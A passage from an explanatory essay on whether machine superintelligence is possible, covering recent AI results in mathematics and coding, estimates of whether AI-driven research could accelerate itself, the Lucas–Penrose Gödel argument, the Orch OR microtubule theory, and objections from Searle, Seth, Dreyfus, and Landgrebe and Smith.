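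For many practical problems of this type, nobody has proved that no quick method exists. A cleverer machine might find one, which would help far more than faster hardware. The exponential time hypothesis is a conjecture that no such method exists for a standard problem in logic. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it, though these may turn out to contain mistakes.

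The limits also apply to finding perfect answers in the worst case, and good answers often take much less computation. A delivery company can save fuel with a good route that isn't the shortest, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without playing perfectly. People face the same hard problems with less computing power. Computational hardness is a reason to reject the idea of an all-knowing machine, but it does not limit machines to human-level intelligence.

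### What machines had done by late 2026

Mathematics offers some of the clearest evidence. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems published by Epoch AI. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the set changed, but the corrections cannot account for most of the gain. Few mathematicians could do as well across so many specialities. However, the problems have known answers, so the benchmark does not test whether a system can choose a good question or develop a new theory.

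Other results come closer to original research. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They also mention that AI translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The translation involved about 500,000 lines of code and took less than two weeks.

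Results in AI research are more mixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. They also describe Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers on decisions that arise in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

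Most of these successes are in areas where a computer can easily check an attempt. It can test whether a translated program behaves like the original, or time an algorithm to see whether it is faster. A machine can then use its speed and copies to make thousands of attempts and keep the best. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether the machines have better ideas than people or simply try more of them. Extra attempts are less useful where checking is slow or a matter of judgement, and Cunningham and colleagues expect slower progress there.

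### Can machines improve machines?

Even if speed and copies do not produce a better mind directly, a machine might use them to design one. Repeating this step is the loop behind the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop could run through a research organisation made up of people, AI agents and computers, without any one program rewriting its own code, but AI helping with research is not evidence of a sustained loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. Each system has to help build a successor that is better at the next round of improvement, achieving as much with less work or more with the same resources, and these gains have to continue from one system to the next.

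The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an early version in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and machines now do the research. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

If the first doubling of computing speed took two years and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, speed would become infinite within four years. But the twentieth doubling would have to take two minutes, and no factory can make a new generation of chips that quickly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if each generation takes some fixed minimum time, however large the improvement. Growth could still be very fast. A system that doubled its abilities every month would improve 4,096-fold in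 a year.

Improvements may also become harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort has risen across a range of industries while each unit of effort has yielded less. The loop speeds up only if machines get better at research faster than research gets harder.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure which effect is winning. They ask whether AI could make its own progress speed up with no growth in the number of researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

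1. The return to research effort. Researchers have been able to reach a given level of ability with a third as much computing each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.
2. The gain in research effort from one extra point on the index. This is the least certain of the three.
3. The gain in ability from more efficient algorithms. The estimate is 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

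The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

1 × gain per point × 6.5 > 1

Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09.

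At that rate, a year's tripling in algorithmic efficiency would add about 7 points, which would multiply research effort by about 1.9. But effort has to triple to keep progress at its present pace, so the loop cannot yet run on its own, and people and chips have to supply the rest.

The calculation is rough, as its makers say. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration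 in the near future.

Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might soon fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two costly processes and AI can improve only one of them. The other soon accounts for most of the cost, just as waiting does in Amdahl's law. Some components also have little room to improve. A routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double in speed. Progress would then come in spurts. Shortages of computing power for experiments, or of good data, could have the same effect. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has separately argued in a July 2026 report that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after machines do all the research (cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026).

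Forecasts of the loop differ partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, the median expert in a survey by the evaluation group METR gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor. Clark's forecast could come true without any acceleration, because the system might build its successor no faster than people would have.

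## Does Gödel's theorem or quantum physics show that minds are not computers?

Some sceptics reject step 3 because they believe mathematics shows that human minds are more than computers. They rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Roger Penrose later added a theory about quantum physics in the brain, because he needed a physical process that no computer could imitate. The mathematical argument has a gap that its defenders have not closed, and no experiment has found the process Penrose needs.

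### A true sentence without a proof

A formal system is a list of starting assumptions, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so exact that a computer can check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove (*Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

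Gödel found such a statement by giving every formula and every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. For any system F, his method produces a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in F". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G has no proof in F, which makes G true.

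His second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that no machine could be a complete model of a human mind. The Oxford philosopher's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine can do everything a certain mathematician's mind can do.
2. The machine follows definite rules, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
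3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as a truth.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. She can therefore do something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

F could be any consistent system that includes arithmetic, so Lucas concluded that the mind is not a machine of any kind. If he was right, no computer could have all of a person's cognitive abilities, even in principle (*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

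Adding G to the machine's axioms produces a new system with a Gödel sentence of its own. An engineer could program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever, but Lucas replied that the program would still follow a finite rule, so the enlarged system would again have a Gödel sentence that a mathematician could see to be true.

Turing had objected that a person who outwits one machine in this way has not outwitted all machines at once. Lucas answered that he did not need to. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine and he then finds something it cannot do. A single failure, however trivial, would show that the machine was not the same as a mind.

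This answer makes the argument much less relevant to superintelligence. Lucas allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he described the question they could not answer as "niggling". A machine that failed to recognise that one peculiar sentence about numbers is true could still be a superintelligence.

### Penrose's second version

Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He wrote of soundness, which is stronger than consistency, since a sound system proves only true statements. Critics objected that a mathematician might be unable to tell whether the system describing her own mind was sound. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid this difficulty with an argument in which she does not have to inspect the system at all. A summary quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* gives its main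 steps, which in outline are:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with one added assumption, that she is F. On the same supposition, F′ is also sound.
4. She can therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
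6. But F′ should include everything she can work out once she supposes that she is F. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her reasoning.

The mathematician's trust in her own reasoning now does the work that an inspection of F did before.

### Where the argument breaks down

The philosopher Hilary Putnam identified the main problem in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. A machine that runs F can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. If F describes her own reasoning, she must know that her reasoning is consistent, and by the second theorem F cannot prove that.

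Lucas saw the difficulty and wrote, "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are." But mathematicians can be wrong about whether their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Mathematicians have good reasons to accept the Gödel sentence of ordinary arithmetic. They can prove that arithmetic is consistent by using the stronger axioms of set theory. But a computer program with those axioms can give the same proof, so the ability to reason about a system from outside it is not unique to people.

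The mathematician may also be inconsistent. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and under the usual rules of logic an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas regarded people's contradictions as mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, because people try to correct the ones they notice.

But a machine could also correct its mistakes. Lucas discusses a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers for a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops any that lead to a contradiction. He replies that the machine would need definite rules for choosing these statements, and that Gödel's method would apply to the rules. His reply is inadequate because the theorem applies only to sets of statements that some program can list, and there may be no program that can list the statements such a machine will never withdraw.

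The mathematician could also be a machine but be unable to find out which one. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf argued that Lucas had shown, at most, that she could not both be a machine and know which one she was. To write down her own Gödel sentence, she would need an exact description of F. If F described a whole brain, it might have to include the strength of every synapse. She might not recognise the result as a description of herself, let alone see that it was consistent. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar objection to Penrose in 1995.

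Penrose's second version avoids this objection, since the mathematician only supposes that she is F. Chalmers therefore questioned the premise that she knows her own reasoning to be sound, arguing that it leads to a contradiction even if she is not a machine. The contradiction in step 6 may therefore show that she lacks this knowledge rather than that her mind is more than a computer. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the logician Solomon Feferman also criticised technical errors in Penrose's treatment of the logic.

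The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the problem with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This doesn't show that other people's minds have a power that Lucas's lacks, because each of them faces a similar sentence with their own name in it.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems. According to the philosopher Peter Koellner, he argued only that they imply a weaker claim, not that they rule out a mechanical mind. Gödel presented the weaker claim, now known as Gödel's disjunction, in a 1951 lecture. It is that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve.

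To see why, suppose that the mind is equivalent to a machine running a consistent system F. There is then a statement that the machine can neither prove nor disprove, so people will never settle it either. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to deny the equivalence. Gödel himself thought that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not claim to have proved it. Krajewski (2020), who sets out refutations of both Lucas and Penrose, credits Gödel with the essential point.

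The disjunction is about an idealised mind with unlimited time and memory. Real mathematicians prove only a finite number of theorems in their lifetimes, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. No record of what people have proved could therefore show that they surpass all machines.

### Quantum collapse in microtubules

Penrose believed he had shown that human understanding is non-computable, meaning that no program could reproduce it, however long the program ran. He then needed a non-computable physical process in the brain, and he looked for one in an unsolved problem of quantum physics.

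A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of different states, such as a particle in two places. When somebody measures the particle, they find it in only one place. Physicists call this change collapse, and disagree about how it happens or whether it really happens at all. Penrose proposed that gravity causes it. In his view, an object in two places bends space and time in two different ways, and this combination is unstable. It should collapse by itself after a time of about:

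t = ħ ÷ E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy needed to separate the object's mass from itself. More mass in superposition makes E larger and the collapse faster. Penrose also suggested that the result of the collapse is non-computable.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide that help cells keep their shape. They are made of a protein called tubulin. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulin molecules enter a shared superposition of different shapes, and each collapse of such a superposition produces a moment of consciousness and influences the firing of neurons.

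*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes how the timing and scale of collapse in Penrose and Hameroff's theory have changed. The original version has a collapse every 25 milliseconds, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in superposition. Since 2014, Penrose and Hameroff have also considered collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition then has to last for much less time but include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in every 10,000 in the brain.

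### How long can a superposition last?

A superposition in the brain has to survive constant collisions with water molecules and ions. Each collision carries away information about where the particles are, and the superposition soon stops having any detectable effect. Physicists call this process decoherence.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence happens in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A superposition of firing and not firing would therefore put all these ions on both sides of the membrane at once, and collisions would destroy it in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance in a superposition of two places along the tube and found that a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

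In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. They agreed that superpositions of firing neurons were unlikely but said that Orch OR did not need them. In Tegmark's formula, a superposition lasts longer if its two states are closer together. He had assumed a separation of 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule. Orch OR requires a separation of only about the width of an atomic nucleus, which is seven orders of magnitude smaller. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that ordered water and a surrounding protein gel might extend this to 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds.

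| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a firing neuron (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Time needed by Orch OR's faster version | 10⁻⁷ |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with ordered water and gel | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Time needed by Orch OR's original version | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Speech, thought and movement | 10⁻² to 1 |

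Hagan and colleagues also objected that Tegmark's formula implies that superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what experiments find. *Quantum Models of Mind* argues that they misjudged the relevant temperature range.

The reply shows that Tegmark's figure for microtubules does not rule out Orch OR. But the original version of the theory still depends on shielding that nobody has demonstrated in a living brain. The faster version needs coherence to last for less time but across far more tubulins, and Tegmark's formula gives shorter coherence times when more electric charges are involved.

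### Microtubules in the laboratory

Recent experiments have found effects in microtubules that may be quantum, though over very short distances or under artificial conditions. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and can pass the energy to its neighbours. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which this energy travelled 6.6 nanometres through microtubules in solution. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Ma and Wang think that classical physics alone cannot easily explain the 6.6-nanometre distance. But this distance is shorter than a single pair of tubulin molecules, and Orch OR requires a superposition across billions of them.

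Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, studied whether many tryptophans can emit light together, a quantum effect called superradiance. They calculated that the effect would be strong in networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans. They also measured the share of absorbed light that smaller samples re-emitted. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* reports the results as 12.4% for free tryptophan, 6.8% for pairs of tubulin molecules and 17.6% for whole microtubules. The increase from pairs to microtubules fits the prediction, but the measurements used ultraviolet light on samples in solution. They did not test whether neurons use the effect and did not involve gravitational collapse.

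### Do microtubules explain anaesthesia?

Anaesthetics offer a way to test Orch OR in living animals. If they cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules, drugs that stabilise microtubules should delay it.

Khan, Huang and colleagues tested this on eight male rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They repeatedly gave each rat the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. After an injection of the stabiliser epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight took longer than before. The researchers timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

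But every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions, so growing tolerance to isoflurane may explain some of the delay. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance added at most 40 seconds and concluded that it could not explain the whole delay. However, in a separate group of four rats that received no epothilone B, the average time also rose, by 69 seconds, over about ten weeks. When the researchers left out eight outlying measurements from the main experiment, the interval for the drug's effect fell to 13–43 seconds.

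A larger experiment in mice found the opposite effect. *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025) reports that 12 mice received epothilone D, a related stabiliser, every day for two weeks, while 12 others received salt water. Half of the treated mice could no longer turn over at 0.75% isoflurane, compared with 0.97% for the control group, so the drug made them easier to anaesthetise. Another stabiliser, paclitaxel, made mice slightly harder to anaesthetise.

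Ma and Wang nevertheless describe the mouse results as a broad replication of the rat study. *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, calls them dramatic confirmation that drugs acting on microtubules affect anaesthesia. The mouse results support that general claim, but not the more specific prediction that stabilisers delay unconsciousness. The two experiments differed in species, drug, dose and method, so neither refutes the other.

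Isoflurane also affects other parts of the cell. Kanaya (2025) reports that mice with an altered form of RyR1, a protein that isoflurane normally activates, resisted the anaesthetic. Even a consistent effect of microtubule drugs would not require a quantum explanation, because microtubules transport materials inside neurons, and a drug that disturbs this transport could change how the neurons signal. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be compatible with such classical explanations.

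### Quantum does not mean non-computable

Supporters of the quantum theory of mind often move between three claims: that quantum effects occur in neurons, that these effects matter to thought, and that they do something no computer could do. Only the third claim would refute computationalism.

Quantum effects occur in neurons, since all chemistry depends on quantum physics. According to *What is quantum biology?*, it is an open question whether living things use superpositions on larger scales. The experiments on microtubules and anaesthetics have not shown that such superpositions contribute to thought.

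Even if quantum effects did contribute to thinking, a computer could still simulate them, because standard quantum mechanics is computable. Given a system's starting state and the forces acting on it, a program can calculate the probability of each result to any desired precision. The calculation may be far too slow to be useful. Describing n two-state particles can require 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles and more than the number of atoms in the visible universe for 300. A brain that relied on large superpositions might therefore be impractical to simulate on ordinary hardware, and Carlsmith's estimates of the computing power needed to match it could be far too low. But engineers are already building quantum computers, which would need only about as many quantum units as the system they simulate. Quantum computers can be much faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer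 with enough time and memory could solve every problem they can.

The randomness of quantum measurements also fails to show that minds are not computers. A program can produce random results with the same probabilities, using a physical source of randomness if necessary. The measurements would go beyond computation only if their results followed a pattern that no program could reproduce.

Penrose understood this, so he proposed new physics instead of relying on standard quantum mechanics. His theory requires that gravity causes collapse, that the results are non-computable, and that neurons use them. None of the microtubule experiments tested whether the results are non-computable. It is hard to see how any experiment could, because a program can reproduce any finite list of results.

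Penrose expected non-computable physics in the brain mainly because of the argument from Gödel's theorem, so objections to that argument also weaken his physical theory. Even if he were right about both the argument and the physics, engineers might eventually build a device that used the same kind of collapse. It would still be a machine, though not a computer in Turing's sense, and nothing in his argument rules out making it larger and faster than a brain.

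## Do understanding, consciousness or a living body put human intelligence beyond computation?

Most sceptics about machine intelligence do not rely on Gödel's theorem or new physics. Some argue that a computer could never understand or feel anything, however well it performed. Others argue that no computer could perform as well as a person, because human skill depends on having a body, because nobody can model a living mind, or because human behaviour is too hard to learn from data. Only the arguments about performance could undermine step 3, because superintelligence is defined by what a system can do.

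### The case for computationalism

The usual argument that a computer could match a human mind starts from physics:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system as precisely as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
3. A computer could therefore simulate a brain, including the signals it would send to the muscles in response to signals from the senses.
4. A simulation that responded as the brain does would solve the problems that the brain solves.

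The second step is a version of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It goes further than the older Church–Turing thesis, which covers only what a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) point out in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. But the known laws of physics seem to be computable, and no experiment has found a process that violates it.

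The simulation would not have to reproduce every spike in the original brain. Neurons are noisy, so the same brain would respond slightly differently if it faced the same situation twice. A simulation that differed from the original by no more than that would be just as good at chess or law.

The argument is about competence and leaves open whether the simulation would have any experiences. It also shows only that a simulation is possible in principle, and engineers would have to learn enough about how the brain works to build one.

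### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are questions about a story and the ones he sends out are answers. Even if the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still doesn't understand Chinese.

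A computer running the same program would do only what Searle does in the room. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself to produce understanding. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. If a man in a story stormed out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, the program could answer that he had not eaten it.

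The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Searle's answer assumes that any understanding in his head would have to be his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the virtual mind reply, which drops this assumption. Running the program might create a second mind with its own memories and opinions, just as one computer can run two characters in a video game. The philosopher David Cole imagines someone outside the room asking, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's. His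 failure to understand Chinese therefore does not rule out another mind in the room that does. The reply weakens Searle's argument but does not prove strong AI, because it does not show that a second mind exists.

Searle thought that even a simulation of every synapse would not produce understanding. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in water pipes that copy the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He compared this with a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't get anyone wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that a simulated calculator really does add, so the disagreement is about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition.

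The answer is clearer for competence, because a simulated Chinese speaker can give correct answers whether or not it understands Chinese. Searle accepted that a system could match a native speaker's inputs and outputs without understanding anything. He also regarded the brain as a machine, and expected that a nonliving, artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too.

### Does consciousness require life?

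In a related argument, the University of Sussex neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough for it (*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, 2025). One reason, given in Alex O'Connor's podcast episode with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, is that some neurons interact with metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive. A complete simulation of a brain would therefore have to include metabolism too. An engineer can move a program from one computer to another, but it may be impossible to separate what a brain computes from what keeps its cells alive.

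Seth's conclusion is milder than the podcast's title. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the present path but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He also warns that people are biased judges because they tend to read human qualities into machines and assume that intelligence and consciousness go together.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to give them to a nonliving machine. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems. It concludes that nobody is likely to set convincing limits on which materials can support consciousness. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so experiments cannot yet settle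 the dispute.

Seth's argument would limit what machines can do only if some cognitive task required consciousness, and he distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. A simulation built to perform cognitive tasks could leave out any metabolism that does not change the signals between neurons. Including the metabolism that does change them would take more computing power but would not put the tasks beyond computation.

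### Relevance, skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would fail to perform. His RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) described how early success in game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition had given way to disappointment. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, a chess program that Simon had helped write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

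Dreyfus argued that programs lacked the human abilities to notice things at the edge of attention, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four types and concluded that two of them would need computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only prototype.

His later work concentrates on how people know what is relevant. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, gives the example of betting on a horse race. A bettor can usually consider only the horse's age, past performance, jockey and competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and a programmer cannot list every fact that might matter. Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party,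 along with the facts normally relevant to each. Dreyfus objected that the program would then have to recognise which situation it was in, which would require another description, and so on without end.

Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because experience changes how a situation looks to them, so they do not search through stored facts. For example, someone in a classroom that gets too warm feels drawn to open a window and ignores the chalk dust in the corners. What stands out depends on a person's needs, body and culture. Dreyfus therefore thought a machine could act intelligently in the human world only if its program included a detailed model of a body like ours, with our desires, pleasures and pains. He saw no chance of anyone building such a model.

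Dreyfus was right about Simon's timetable, since Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until thirty years after the deadline. He also identified a real weakness in programs that follow hand-written rules. But by 2026 computers had made great advances in all four areas he had called stagnant, mostly with a different method. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which Hubert Dreyfus wrote with his brother Stuart, contrasts rule-based AI with networks that learn. A language model is such a network. Training adjusts it so that its response depends on all the preceding text, which is closer to Dreyfus's account of skill than to Minsky's lists. If the text mentions the jockey's fight, the model can take the fight into account without a rule about jockeys.

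Language models acquired this ability without a human body or a detailed model of one. That counts strongly against Dreyfus's claim about bodies, at least for tasks that people can do in writing. Success at mathematics and programming does not show that a robot could nurse a patient or mend a roof, but a system could be superintelligent without manual skill.

Dreyfus also did not think that simulating a brain was impossible in principle. He thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had programmed a model of how a rabbit's brain responds to smells, might be on the right track.

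### Can anyone model a mind well enough to build one?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They first made the case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). They are strict materialists, so they do not believe in an extra, non-physical ingredient. Their argument is about mathematics:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
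2. Mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can do only what some mathematical model specifies.
4. No computer can therefore reproduce human intelligence.

By a complex system they mean one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They add that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that the average over one long history can differ from the average over many cases. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances:

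Average growth across many players: (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05

Typical growth for one player over time: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

The group's average wealth rises by 5% per round because a few players win enormous sums, but almost every player loses about 5% per round. Data about the group would therefore mislead someone deciding whether to play.

Machine learning has a similar weakness. A network that does well on its training examples is sure to do well on new cases only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common as it was in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing.

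A short program can model the gamble and calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, so non-ergodicity alone is not enough to support their argument. The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that a machine will fail. People have no guarantee that their experience will prepare them for the future, yet they often cope.

Landgrebe and Smith object to the simulation argument because they think nobody could obtain the equations for a brain or measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They do not claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had the right equations. They also argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict what happens in an open environment. But a person's life is also a single course of events, and a simulated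 person whose life took a different course from the original's could be just as intelligent. The number of particles matters only if intelligence depends on the exact state of each one, which is unlikely in an organ that works at body temperature, where molecules constantly collide.

A more serious problem is the assumption that an intelligent machine must reproduce the human organism. Landgrebe and Smith note that drugs or illness can disrupt thought by disturbing only part of the brain, and conclude that intelligence requires the whole system. This is evidence that a brain needs its own parts, but it doesn't show that every intelligent machine needs the same ones, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain.

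A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, and some defenders of AI rely on this theorem. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that it does not show that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained networks can cope with new situations.

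Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail when they meet sequences of words missing from their training material. They support this with evidence that popular tests exaggerate what models can do. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems had scored about 80%. Several models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But some of the tests rejected correct programs, which lowers scores rather than inflating them.

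On SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code, leading models initially scored about 23%. Landgrebe and Smith caution that these tasks are also longer and harder. But solving nearly a quarter of these hard, unfamiliar problems is not the failure they predict. They also acknowledge that models keep making measurable progress on tests designed to prevent leaks, and that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis.

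Mathematics offers further evidence against them. When a model proves a theorem nobody had proved before and a computer checks every step, a leaked answer cannot explain the result. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is not a complex system in their sense. But they have also argued that AI cannot emulate dialogue, because context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting, and language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. The models still make mistakes that people would not, so the record does not show that machines can do everything people can, but it makes it hard to believe that a general barrier stops them from coping with new situations.

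### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

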